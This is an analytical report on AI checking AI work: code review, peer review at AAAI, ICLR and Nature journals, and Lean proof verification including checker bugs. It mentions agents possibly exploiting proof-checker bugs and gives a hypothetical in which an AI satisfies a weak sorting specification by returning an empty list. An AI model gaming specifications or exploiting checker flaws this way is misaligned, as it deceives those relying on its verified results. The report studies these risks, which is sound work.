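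But the libraries can reveal mistakes only in the functions they use. If the real Okta does something undocumented when 5,000 people log in at once, the copy probably won't, so StrongDM's software could pass every scenario and still fail for a customer. Running some of the scenarios on the real service would help find such differences.

McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or roughly $20,000 a month. Willison says that cost would make the method far less interesting to him.

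Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). The sale is weak evidence about the factory because StrongDM was in business before the AI team existed. A short post by StrongDM describes the factory as what happens "when validation replaces code review", but gives no count of errors that reached customers.

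### Which checks are independent of the coding model?

Neither team replaced human reading with a single check.

| Check | What it can establish | How far it depends on AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reviews by other agents | Whether the code looks right | Codex agents write the reviews |
| OpenAI: running the application | What the software does and how fast | Codex chooses what to try and interprets the result |
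| OpenAI: linters | Whether the code follows fixed rules | Codex wrote the linters, but people chose the rules |
| OpenAI: test before release | Whether the main functions work | A person approves the result |
| StrongDM: hidden scenarios | Whether users would get what they need | People select the scenarios, and a model judges results |
| StrongDM: copies of services | Whether the software works with the copies | Agents built the copies, but outside libraries test them |

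Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's method is circular because the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. This fairly describes StrongDM's judging and OpenAI's reviewing agents. How much this circularity matters depends on how often the agents miss the same errors, as in the formula for two reviewers.

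This criticism applies less to checks that run the software. If a service takes 900 milliseconds to start, the timer will show 900 whichever model reads it. The model could still fail to measure the startup time, or misunderstand what the user wanted. A more capable model would make such mistakes less often, but someone outside the loop still has to find out how often it makes them.

### A company that doubled its output

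Most companies have not abolished human review, but it can still shrink. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

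The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Other things changed over the same period, and the study's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%.

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to deal with. Review changed as follows:

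| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully for an hour or only glanced at it, and the records don't show which. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI review and automatic approval replace human review for some changes.

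Human attention to code has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. People may therefore be reading all code less closely, though some of the other changes were probably also written by AI without leaving a trace.

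### What a revert rate cannot show

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality at the company that doubled its output. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

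This is evidence against the prediction that unread AI code soon breaks everything. But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty. Its developers notice 40 of the faulty changes and revert 20, so the revert rate is 2%. A year later the company merges 2,000 changes, 150 of them faulty, and its developers notice 80 and revert 40. The revert rate is still 2%, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 10 to 70.

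Such a fault can last a long time. On the payroll firm's server, switching off the extra login step broke nothing, so nobody had any reason to undo it. A revert rate would also miss code that works today but that nobody will be able to change safely next year.

At the same company, with AI use at its April 2026 level, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times as high as without AI, while the number of all pull requests was 1.8 times as high. The developers may have been fixing old bugs that AI had made easier to fix, or new bugs that AI had introduced. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's records of reported bugs.

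### Much more code, slightly more software

If people are the bottleneck once code is written, much faster coding should produce only a little more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers by matching each adopter of AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Together, the tools increased commits, the small steps in which programmers save their work, by 180%. But they increased the number of projects developers contributed to by only 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

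Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the stage before, X, with human effort, H. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. If both count equally, an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple, a single stage produces

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

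When the supply of code (X) and the work people do (H) are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises X to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by no more than 26%.

H includes reviewing, deciding what to release and preparing it for users, so the study can't show how much a company would gain by dropping human review. It also measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

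The study by Demirer and colleagues offers some support for the claim that deciding what is worth making becomes the hard part. The number of new apps rose moderately across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Many of the extra apps may not have been worth making, or users may need more than three months to find the good ones. The researchers can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

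### Two failures in production

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises press reports based on the company's internal documents. A document prepared for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the phrase was deleted before the meeting.

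Amazon disputes that AI-written code caused any of the incidents and says that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to the company, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake do more damage than they should have. If this is right, the failure resembles the payroll questionnaire more than a bug, because an AI read an outdated document and a person acted on its answer.

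The reports also differ on what Amazon changed. The company says it addressed the problem and updated its internal guidance. NDTV quotes an internal document in which a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, announced temporary practices to add "controlled friction" to changes in the roughly 335 most important retail systems. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* lists two-person review among these practices. The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing any such rule for engineers who use AI. The denial is compatible with a two-person rule that covers every change to a critical system, whether or not AI was used.

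A failure at Anthropic is more informative about review, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the faulty change. On March 26, 2026, the company changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to let users resume old sessions faster. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it keep doing so every turn. The company said this made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

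The change that caused the bug had passed several human and automated reviews, three kinds of automated checks and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says it then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its AI review tool again. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving the tool access to additional code repositories. The retest was easier than ordinary review because the engineers already knew which change was faulty and where the relevant code was. A fairer test would mix the change with a few hundred sound ones and also count the false alarms.

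### Who answers for code nobody read

If an error that nobody had seen in StrongDM's software let an intruder into a customer's systems, the customer might blame the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or StrongDM itself. Stanford Law School argues that existing law does not settle which of them is liable, because it assumes that somebody looked at the work.

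This argument is partly an exaggeration. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer is responsible for a product's compliance regardless of who reviewed the code. Human review was also never as thorough as the argument implies. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved half of all pull requests without comment even before AI wrote most of them.

The analysis is more convincing about what a customer can learn. A truthful supplier would have to say that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it on copies of the customer's services, and that its satisfaction score was above a threshold. No industry standard defines a sufficient score, and the usual purchasing checklists don't cover whether the coding and testing agents share blind spots.

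Suppliers use much the same disclaimers as they did when people wrote all the code, so the customer bears most of the loss if something goes wrong. Stanford Law School suggests that a supplier confident enough to drop human review could offer a warranty based on its scores and scenarios. Unlike a disclaimer, such a warranty would give the supplier a financial reason to look for errors that its own checks miss. No supplier has offered one, partly because insurers have no way to price the risk.

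Some companies want a person's approval on record instead. Yubico, which makes physical security keys, offers a system that stops an agent from putting a change into production until a particular person, present at the machine, signs for it with a key. Like the operations manager's signature on the payroll questionnaire, this signature shows who approved the change but not what that person had looked at.

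## AI reviewers of research papers

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers to read a paper, list its weaknesses and recommend whether to publish it. Their reviews record specific criticisms, whereas a signature records only that somebody approved the work. Many of these reviews are public, so researchers can compare them with AI reviews of the same papers, criticism by criticism. Peer review has produced a larger direct comparison of human and AI reviewing than any other kind of work.

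Rising submissions also give conferences an urgent reason to try AI reviewers. AAAI, a conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as for 2025. It needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous size.

### An AI review for every paper

In autumn 2025, each of the 22,977 papers that reached AAAI's full review got one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps:

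1. Software converts the paper into plain text, and the model receives both this text and the original PDF.
2. The model looks for problems in five stages, which cover the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run Python code to check the evaluations and the mathematics, and it can search the web for earlier work when it judges significance.
3. It combines its findings into a draft review, looks for unsupported claims and misreadings in the draft, and revises it.
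4. Another AI check looks for defects such as a missing section or a clue to the authors' identity, and a person inspects the result.

The whole run took less than a day and cost less than $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The AI did not replace any human reviewer or give scores or recommendations, and people made every decision.

This system could check more than the customer's AI in the payroll example because it could redo calculations and look up earlier papers, but it could not observe the experiments. If an author had invented a plausible column of results, both the AI and the human reviewers would have had little chance of noticing.

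### What a survey can establish

Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members to rate human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. The largest gaps were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three criteria, respondents thought human reviews were less likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors or make unhelpful suggestions.

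Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

A survey can show whether readers found the reviews useful, and it can reveal some mistakes, because authors usually know when a reviewer has misread their paper. It can't measure recall, because respondents can't report errors that everyone missed. The 49.4% is the share of respondents who thought there was a gap, so it is weak evidence of how many errors the AI overlooked.

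The comparison between AI and human reviews has weaknesses too. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors also had less reason to resent the AI reviews, because only human reviewers gave scores that could get a paper rejected. Answering was voluntary, and at least 91% of the AI reviews received no rating.

The mix of raters also differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors gave every review 0 and committee members gave every review 1, whether a human or an AI wrote it, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35. Committee members preferred AI reviews less strongly than authors did, so the mix of raters probably doesn't explain all of the preference, but it could have exaggerated the gaps.

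To measure recall, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared their system with a single prompt that asked for a review.

| Where the planted error was | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
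| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

Dividing the work into stages helped a lot, but the system still missed more than a third of the errors. It also dropped some that it had found. The significance stage caught 53% of the errors in its own area, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%. A customer who reads only an AI's final report could likewise miss problems that the AI found but left out.

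### Rating each criticism separately

Having experts judge each criticism separately can avoid some of the survey's problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists worked in the papers' subfields and spent 469 hours rating, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism.

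Raters judged each criticism in up to three steps. They first decided whether it was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If so, they rated it significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. For example, a complaint about a typo might be correct but only marginally significant. A serious charge of faulty statistics could fail at the last step if the reviewer never said which test was wrong.

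The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, which busy human reviewers often skip. One objected that a physics paper's code would fail on a certain kind of matrix, and supported this by quoting the paper, the code and the documentation of the software it used.

On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two models did about as well as the top-rated humans. The comparison is demanding because Kim and colleagues picked the best human reviewer for each paper after the scientists had rated everyone. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

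However, the comparison favoured the models because their reviews were shorter. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms, and they averaged 4.2, while people averaged 8.8. A person who adds five small but valid remarks to four serious ones lowers their average score without making the review less useful. Carnegie Mellon University, where several of the researchers work, reports that when the same project compared whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated person on 48.6% of papers, so the advantage largely disappeared.

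Most of the models' incorrect criticisms arose because the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over long papers and several files, or exaggerated minor issues. A reader outside the field would find mistakes about conventions hard to spot, since the objections would sound like good scientific practice.

### Why a panel of AI reviewers adds little

Kim and colleagues also compared what different reviewers noticed and found an overlap of 21% between AI reviewers and 3% between human reviewers. One human reviewer raised about 26% of the points that another had raised, which seems to contradict the 3% figure.

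The figures are consistent if the overlap is the percentage of possible pairs of criticisms, one from each reviewer, that match. Two people who make nine criticisms each have 81 possible pairs, so a 3% overlap means they share two or three of their nine points. Two models that make four criticisms each have only 16 pairs, so a 21% overlap means they share about three of their four points. The limit of five criticisms probably explains some of the models' agreement, because reviewers who can name only the most serious faults tend to choose the same ones.

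An extra reviewer helps only by finding faults the others missed, so one AI reviewer can beat a person even though adding more AI reviewers helps little. Suppose a paper has 20 faults, of which an AI finds 8 and a person finds 6. If a second AI also finds 8, but 6 of those are faults the first AI found, the two AIs find 10 in total. If a second person also finds 6, and only one is a fault the first person found, the two people find 11, even though each person found fewer than either AI.

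Combining AI and human reviewers may work better than adding more of either. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points a human reviewer raised, about as many as another human reviewer would, and 26% of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human reviewer had raised.

The problem remained even though the three models came from three different companies. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested a larger panel in a paper submitted on December 3, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), they had eight models from different developers review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. All eight reviews combined still left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named.

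Some of those weaknesses may have been mistaken or matters of opinion, and the measure doesn't count problems that only the models noticed. But it does show that eight AI reviews can't replace the human ones. Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to people's, so their correlated errors would look like a consensus.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR

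AAAI's organisers supplied and labelled their AI reviews. At ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, reviewers used AI on their own initiative, which the 2026 rules allowed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers. A detector of machine-written text had classed 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as AI-generated.

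Those reviews resembled one another slightly more than the rest did. The repetition was much more obvious when Baumann and colleagues had models review 60 of the papers under controlled conditions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas even the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A reviewer could ask many such questions without having read the paper.

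Baumann and colleagues also tested how well scores predicted the conference's decisions. In randomly chosen pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human reviewers' average score was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 71% for AI-generated reviews. The comparison isn't quite fair to the AI reviews, because the people who made the decisions had read all the scores and may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written. The human average probably also used more reviews per paper, which makes it less noisy.

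Bans on AI in peer review are hard to enforce. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML let some reviewers use AI in limited ways and had others promise not to use it at all. The organisers found that about 1% of all reviews broke that promise, and rejected 497 papers as a result. An editor who asks for a human review may therefore get one produced with AI. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) reports that, in a randomised trial at the same conference, allowing limited AI use made reviews 5.5–7% longer but hardly changed scores or decisions.

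AI reviewers can also be manipulated, as Ananya reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026).

Reviews of the same paper have also become more similar in substance. Gusev used a language model to list the problems in each ICLR review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list, so if one review lists five problems, another lists eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%. The average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027.

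Higher overlap can result from better reviewing, since two perfect reviewers would both find every fault. But the average ICLR review listed barely more problems, 7.3 for 2027 compared with 7.2 for 2026, and the number of different problems across three reviews fell from 19.9 to 19.0. A third review now adds about 5.5 new problems, down from 6.1. Authors might even benefit from this drop if the lost criticisms were usually false alarms, but Gusev did not measure whether the criticisms were correct.

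AI use seems to explain part of the change. Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers took ideas from AI and wrote them up in their own words. Gusev takes full responsibility for his paper, but two AI models wrote all its code and text, so its readers also face the problem of checking machine-generated work.

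### Do the models check what they review?

A review can sound expert even if the reviewer never compared one part of the paper with another. In August 2026, Alharbi tested whether large language models make such comparisons, using 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 (*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*). He planted 145 errors in 55 of the submissions and confirmed that a reader could detect each one from the paper itself. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results reported 2.25.

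The two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also instructed to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and the text with the figures. Under the ordinary instructions, neither model caught any case in which Alharbi had reversed the direction of a trend. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

The models' scores were no better. Working from the text alone, the models gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2, whereas human reviewers had given the clear rejections 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Alharbi then had one of the models act as editor and decide whether to accept each paper after reading it and its reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. Because the scores were so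 high, the model and the rule were probably both accepting nearly every paper.

The models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, were far behind the best of 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, which found 96% of the hidden errors in clinical-trial reports, would surely do much better. The effect of the instructions is more likely to hold for newer models. Alharbi's extra instruction nearly doubled recall, and AAAI's separate stages raised it by half, so a customer who asks a model for a "review" may get much less checking than the model can do.

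### A newer model against paid experts

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers is King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (October 2026), which compares 134 human reviews of 124 papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to help authors improve their drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality.

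*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, made by a different company, compared pairs of AI and human reviews without being told which was which and preferred the AI's every time. A model might favour text that sounds like AI, so King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and the AI's advantage remained. Three former journal editors, unaware that AI had written any of the reviews, judged ten pairs each and chose the AI's 26 times out of 30. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

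This weakens one finding of the *Nature*-family study, that older models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. Results from journals are less uniform. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a comparison of reviews of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, in which people raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another comparison, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

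King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice wrote better papers, or study what would happen if every journal switched to AI. At present, if one journal's reviewers miss an error but the journal rejects the paper for another reason, different people at the next journal may still catch the error. If both journals used the same model, it would miss the same kinds of errors at both.

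### AI adjudicators that read AI reviews

Wei and colleagues also tested a more automated arrangement, in which AI adjudicators read a paper's reviews and decide whether to accept it. For one paper that a conference had rejected, all nine adjudicators recommended acceptance after reading AI-written reviews. When they read the original human reviews instead, most recommended rejection.

Newsroom America reports that all nine adjudicating models disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they had AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they had the human reviews. Treating a unanimous vote of nine models as near-certain would be a mistake, because all nine read the same kind of evidence. If the reviews leave out a fatal flaw, more adjudicators won't find it unless they examine the paper themselves.

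But the comparison is biased towards the human reviews, because the conference read them before making its decision. Anyone who reads them is therefore more likely to reach the same verdict. Newsroom America called the AI reviewers' answer wrong in its headline, but the study measured only agreement with people's recorded judgements. It is unknown whether the rejected paper deserved acceptance.

### How consistent human committees are

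Human committees often disagree about which papers to accept. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. As Kim and colleagues recount, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021).

If two committees each accept 25 papers out of 100 and share half of their choices, they disagree about 25 papers. Two committees choosing at random would disagree about 37 or 38. Reading and discussion therefore remove only about a third of the disagreement that chance would produce. A second human committee might well have accepted the paper that Wei's nine adjudicators liked.

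Matching human verdicts is therefore a poor test of an AI reviewer. You and colleagues, whose model of overloaded reviewers appeared earlier, also estimate how closely scores follow a paper's real merit. Reviewers properly check a share q of papers and judge the rest by impression. The ratio r compares the noise in those impressions with the real differences between papers, both measured as variances. If each paper either gets a proper check or doesn't, then

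correlation between score and merit = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q) · r).

If reviewers check one paper in four and r is 1, the correlation is 0.76. You et al. get 0.80 because they square the term (1 − q), but squaring it doesn't follow from their assumption. In either version, an AI that reproduced the human scores perfectly would also reproduce their errors. You et al. would rather have AI test claims directly, for example by comparing a paper's code with its description of the method. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the proof itself.

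Human reviewers are inconsistent, but that does not make AI reviewers interchangeable with them. Much of the disagreement between committees is noise, which a conference can reduce by asking more people. Adding more AI models would help less.

### What editors could leave to AI

Turner thinks King and Worthington's results support giving AI much of the work of helping authors improve a paper, but he wants an accountable person to decide what to publish. Some evidence supports this division. The most common complaint in written comments on the AAAI pilot was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that human ratings distinguished papers chosen for talks at ICLR 2026 from ordinary accepted papers, but none of three models did. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that people's judgement on such questions is also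 unreliable, but an editor is at least accountable for the decision.

King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official prompt for AI review. Authors would run it and revise their paper, then submit the AI's final review with a letter explaining where they disagree with it. The editor would compare that review with a second one, made by AI with a private prompt, and call in human reviewers for hard cases.

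This would probably remove many errors before anyone else read the paper. But a clean result from the public prompt would show mainly that the authors had used it, as when a supplier and a customer run the same check. The private prompt would help to the extent that it made the model notice different things. The editor would also need a way to recognise hard cases. A paper will look easy if neither AI review mentions its main error, so the editor would also have to send a random sample of the easy-looking papers to people.

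## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

An editor who receives a mathematical proof may not need to rely on a random sample, because a computer program called a proof checker can check every step. This is the clearest case of a machine replacing human checking. Unlike a language model, a proof checker applies a fixed set of rules and gives the same answer whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

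### How a proof checker works

A formal proof traces every step back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The writer states both the theorem and the proof in a special language and leaves no step to the reader's judgment. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular system among mathematicians.

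On paper, the proof that the square of an even number is even takes one line: if n = 2k, then n² = 2 × (2k²). In Lean, the writer must also justify each rearrangement of 2k × 2k by a rule of arithmetic. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against its rules. If the writer mistakenly claims that 2k × 2k equals 2 × k², the kernel rejects the proof because no rule permits that step.

The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how many wrong ideas an AI tried first. The drawback is that formal proofs are long. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days.

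A language model's approval of a proof is only an opinion. *Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026) describes how AI agents found a proof and independent reviewer agents checked each result before it was accepted. When agents translated the argument into Lean, they had to change parts of it because Lean could not check some of the steps as written.

AI models are good at finding faults in proofs. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI and meant to prove a famous conjecture. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. But if the models had found no problems, that would not have shown that all 940 pages were right.

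### Seventeen million lines

The conjecture in Masullo's draft was a general form of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns a function called zeta that is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after checking four things:

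1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
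4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Computers did nearly all the work in the last three checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results for all 175,187 files. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. The checks covered five theorems, including one that extends the hypothesis to a family of related functions.

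People had to judge whether the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, and they had done so well before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the statement, which fits on two lines: if zeta is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist can compare that with a textbook in a minute. Because the statement predated his proof, Alpöge also had no opportunity to choose an easier one.

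In December 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how far ordinary factorisation into primes breaks down in other number systems. In this case, the average size of one part of the group is exactly 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the computer check covered the main theorems of both papers, with no added axioms. The check therefore doesn't verify every remark and explanation in the 261 pages. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026), DeepMind had not released the Lean files by December 5, so outside readers could not yet compare the formal theorems with the printed ones.

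### Who checks the checker?

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel had failed to inspect part of an unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove anything.

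People who want more certainty run several checkers, which helps to the extent their errors are independent. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer had copied that part of the design. The Lean team released a fix within an hour of the bug report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed, so up-to-date checkers would have rejected the false proof.

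AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an agent attempt this unprompted. His response to the worry was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under his close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent.

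Bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' tools. With these precautions, errors in a proof are a much smaller worry than whether it proves the right statement.

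### A sorting program that deletes the payroll

Suppose a firm wants a program that sorts salaries from lowest to highest, with a proof that it works. An engineer writes this specification, where L is the list that goes in and f(L) is the list that comes out:

for every list L, no element of f(L) is larger than the one after it.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of salaries, with a proof that the output is in order. The AI writes a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list is in order because it has no element larger than the next. The proof checker Lean therefore correctly accepts the proof, but the program loses the salaries because the engineer forgot to require that the output contain them.

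The specification must also require that each value appear equally often in L and f(L). If it required only that every value in one list appear somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3000, 1200, 3000 into 1200, 3000, and one of two employees who earn the same amount would be missing from the payroll. With the stronger requirement, the only possible output for this input is 1200, 3000, 3000.

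Even this specification would be wrong if the firm had wanted the highest salary first. The kernel can't detect that, because it has no access to what the firm wanted.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a similar example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A careless translation into Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The translated statement is false, so nobody can prove it, and people soon notice the mistake.

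The sorting specification has the opposite fault of requiring too little. This makes the proof easier, so a successful proof doesn't reveal the fault. Buzzard discusses an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable for mistakes that would have made the theorem false, but the proof doesn't rule out mistakes that made the theorem weaker.

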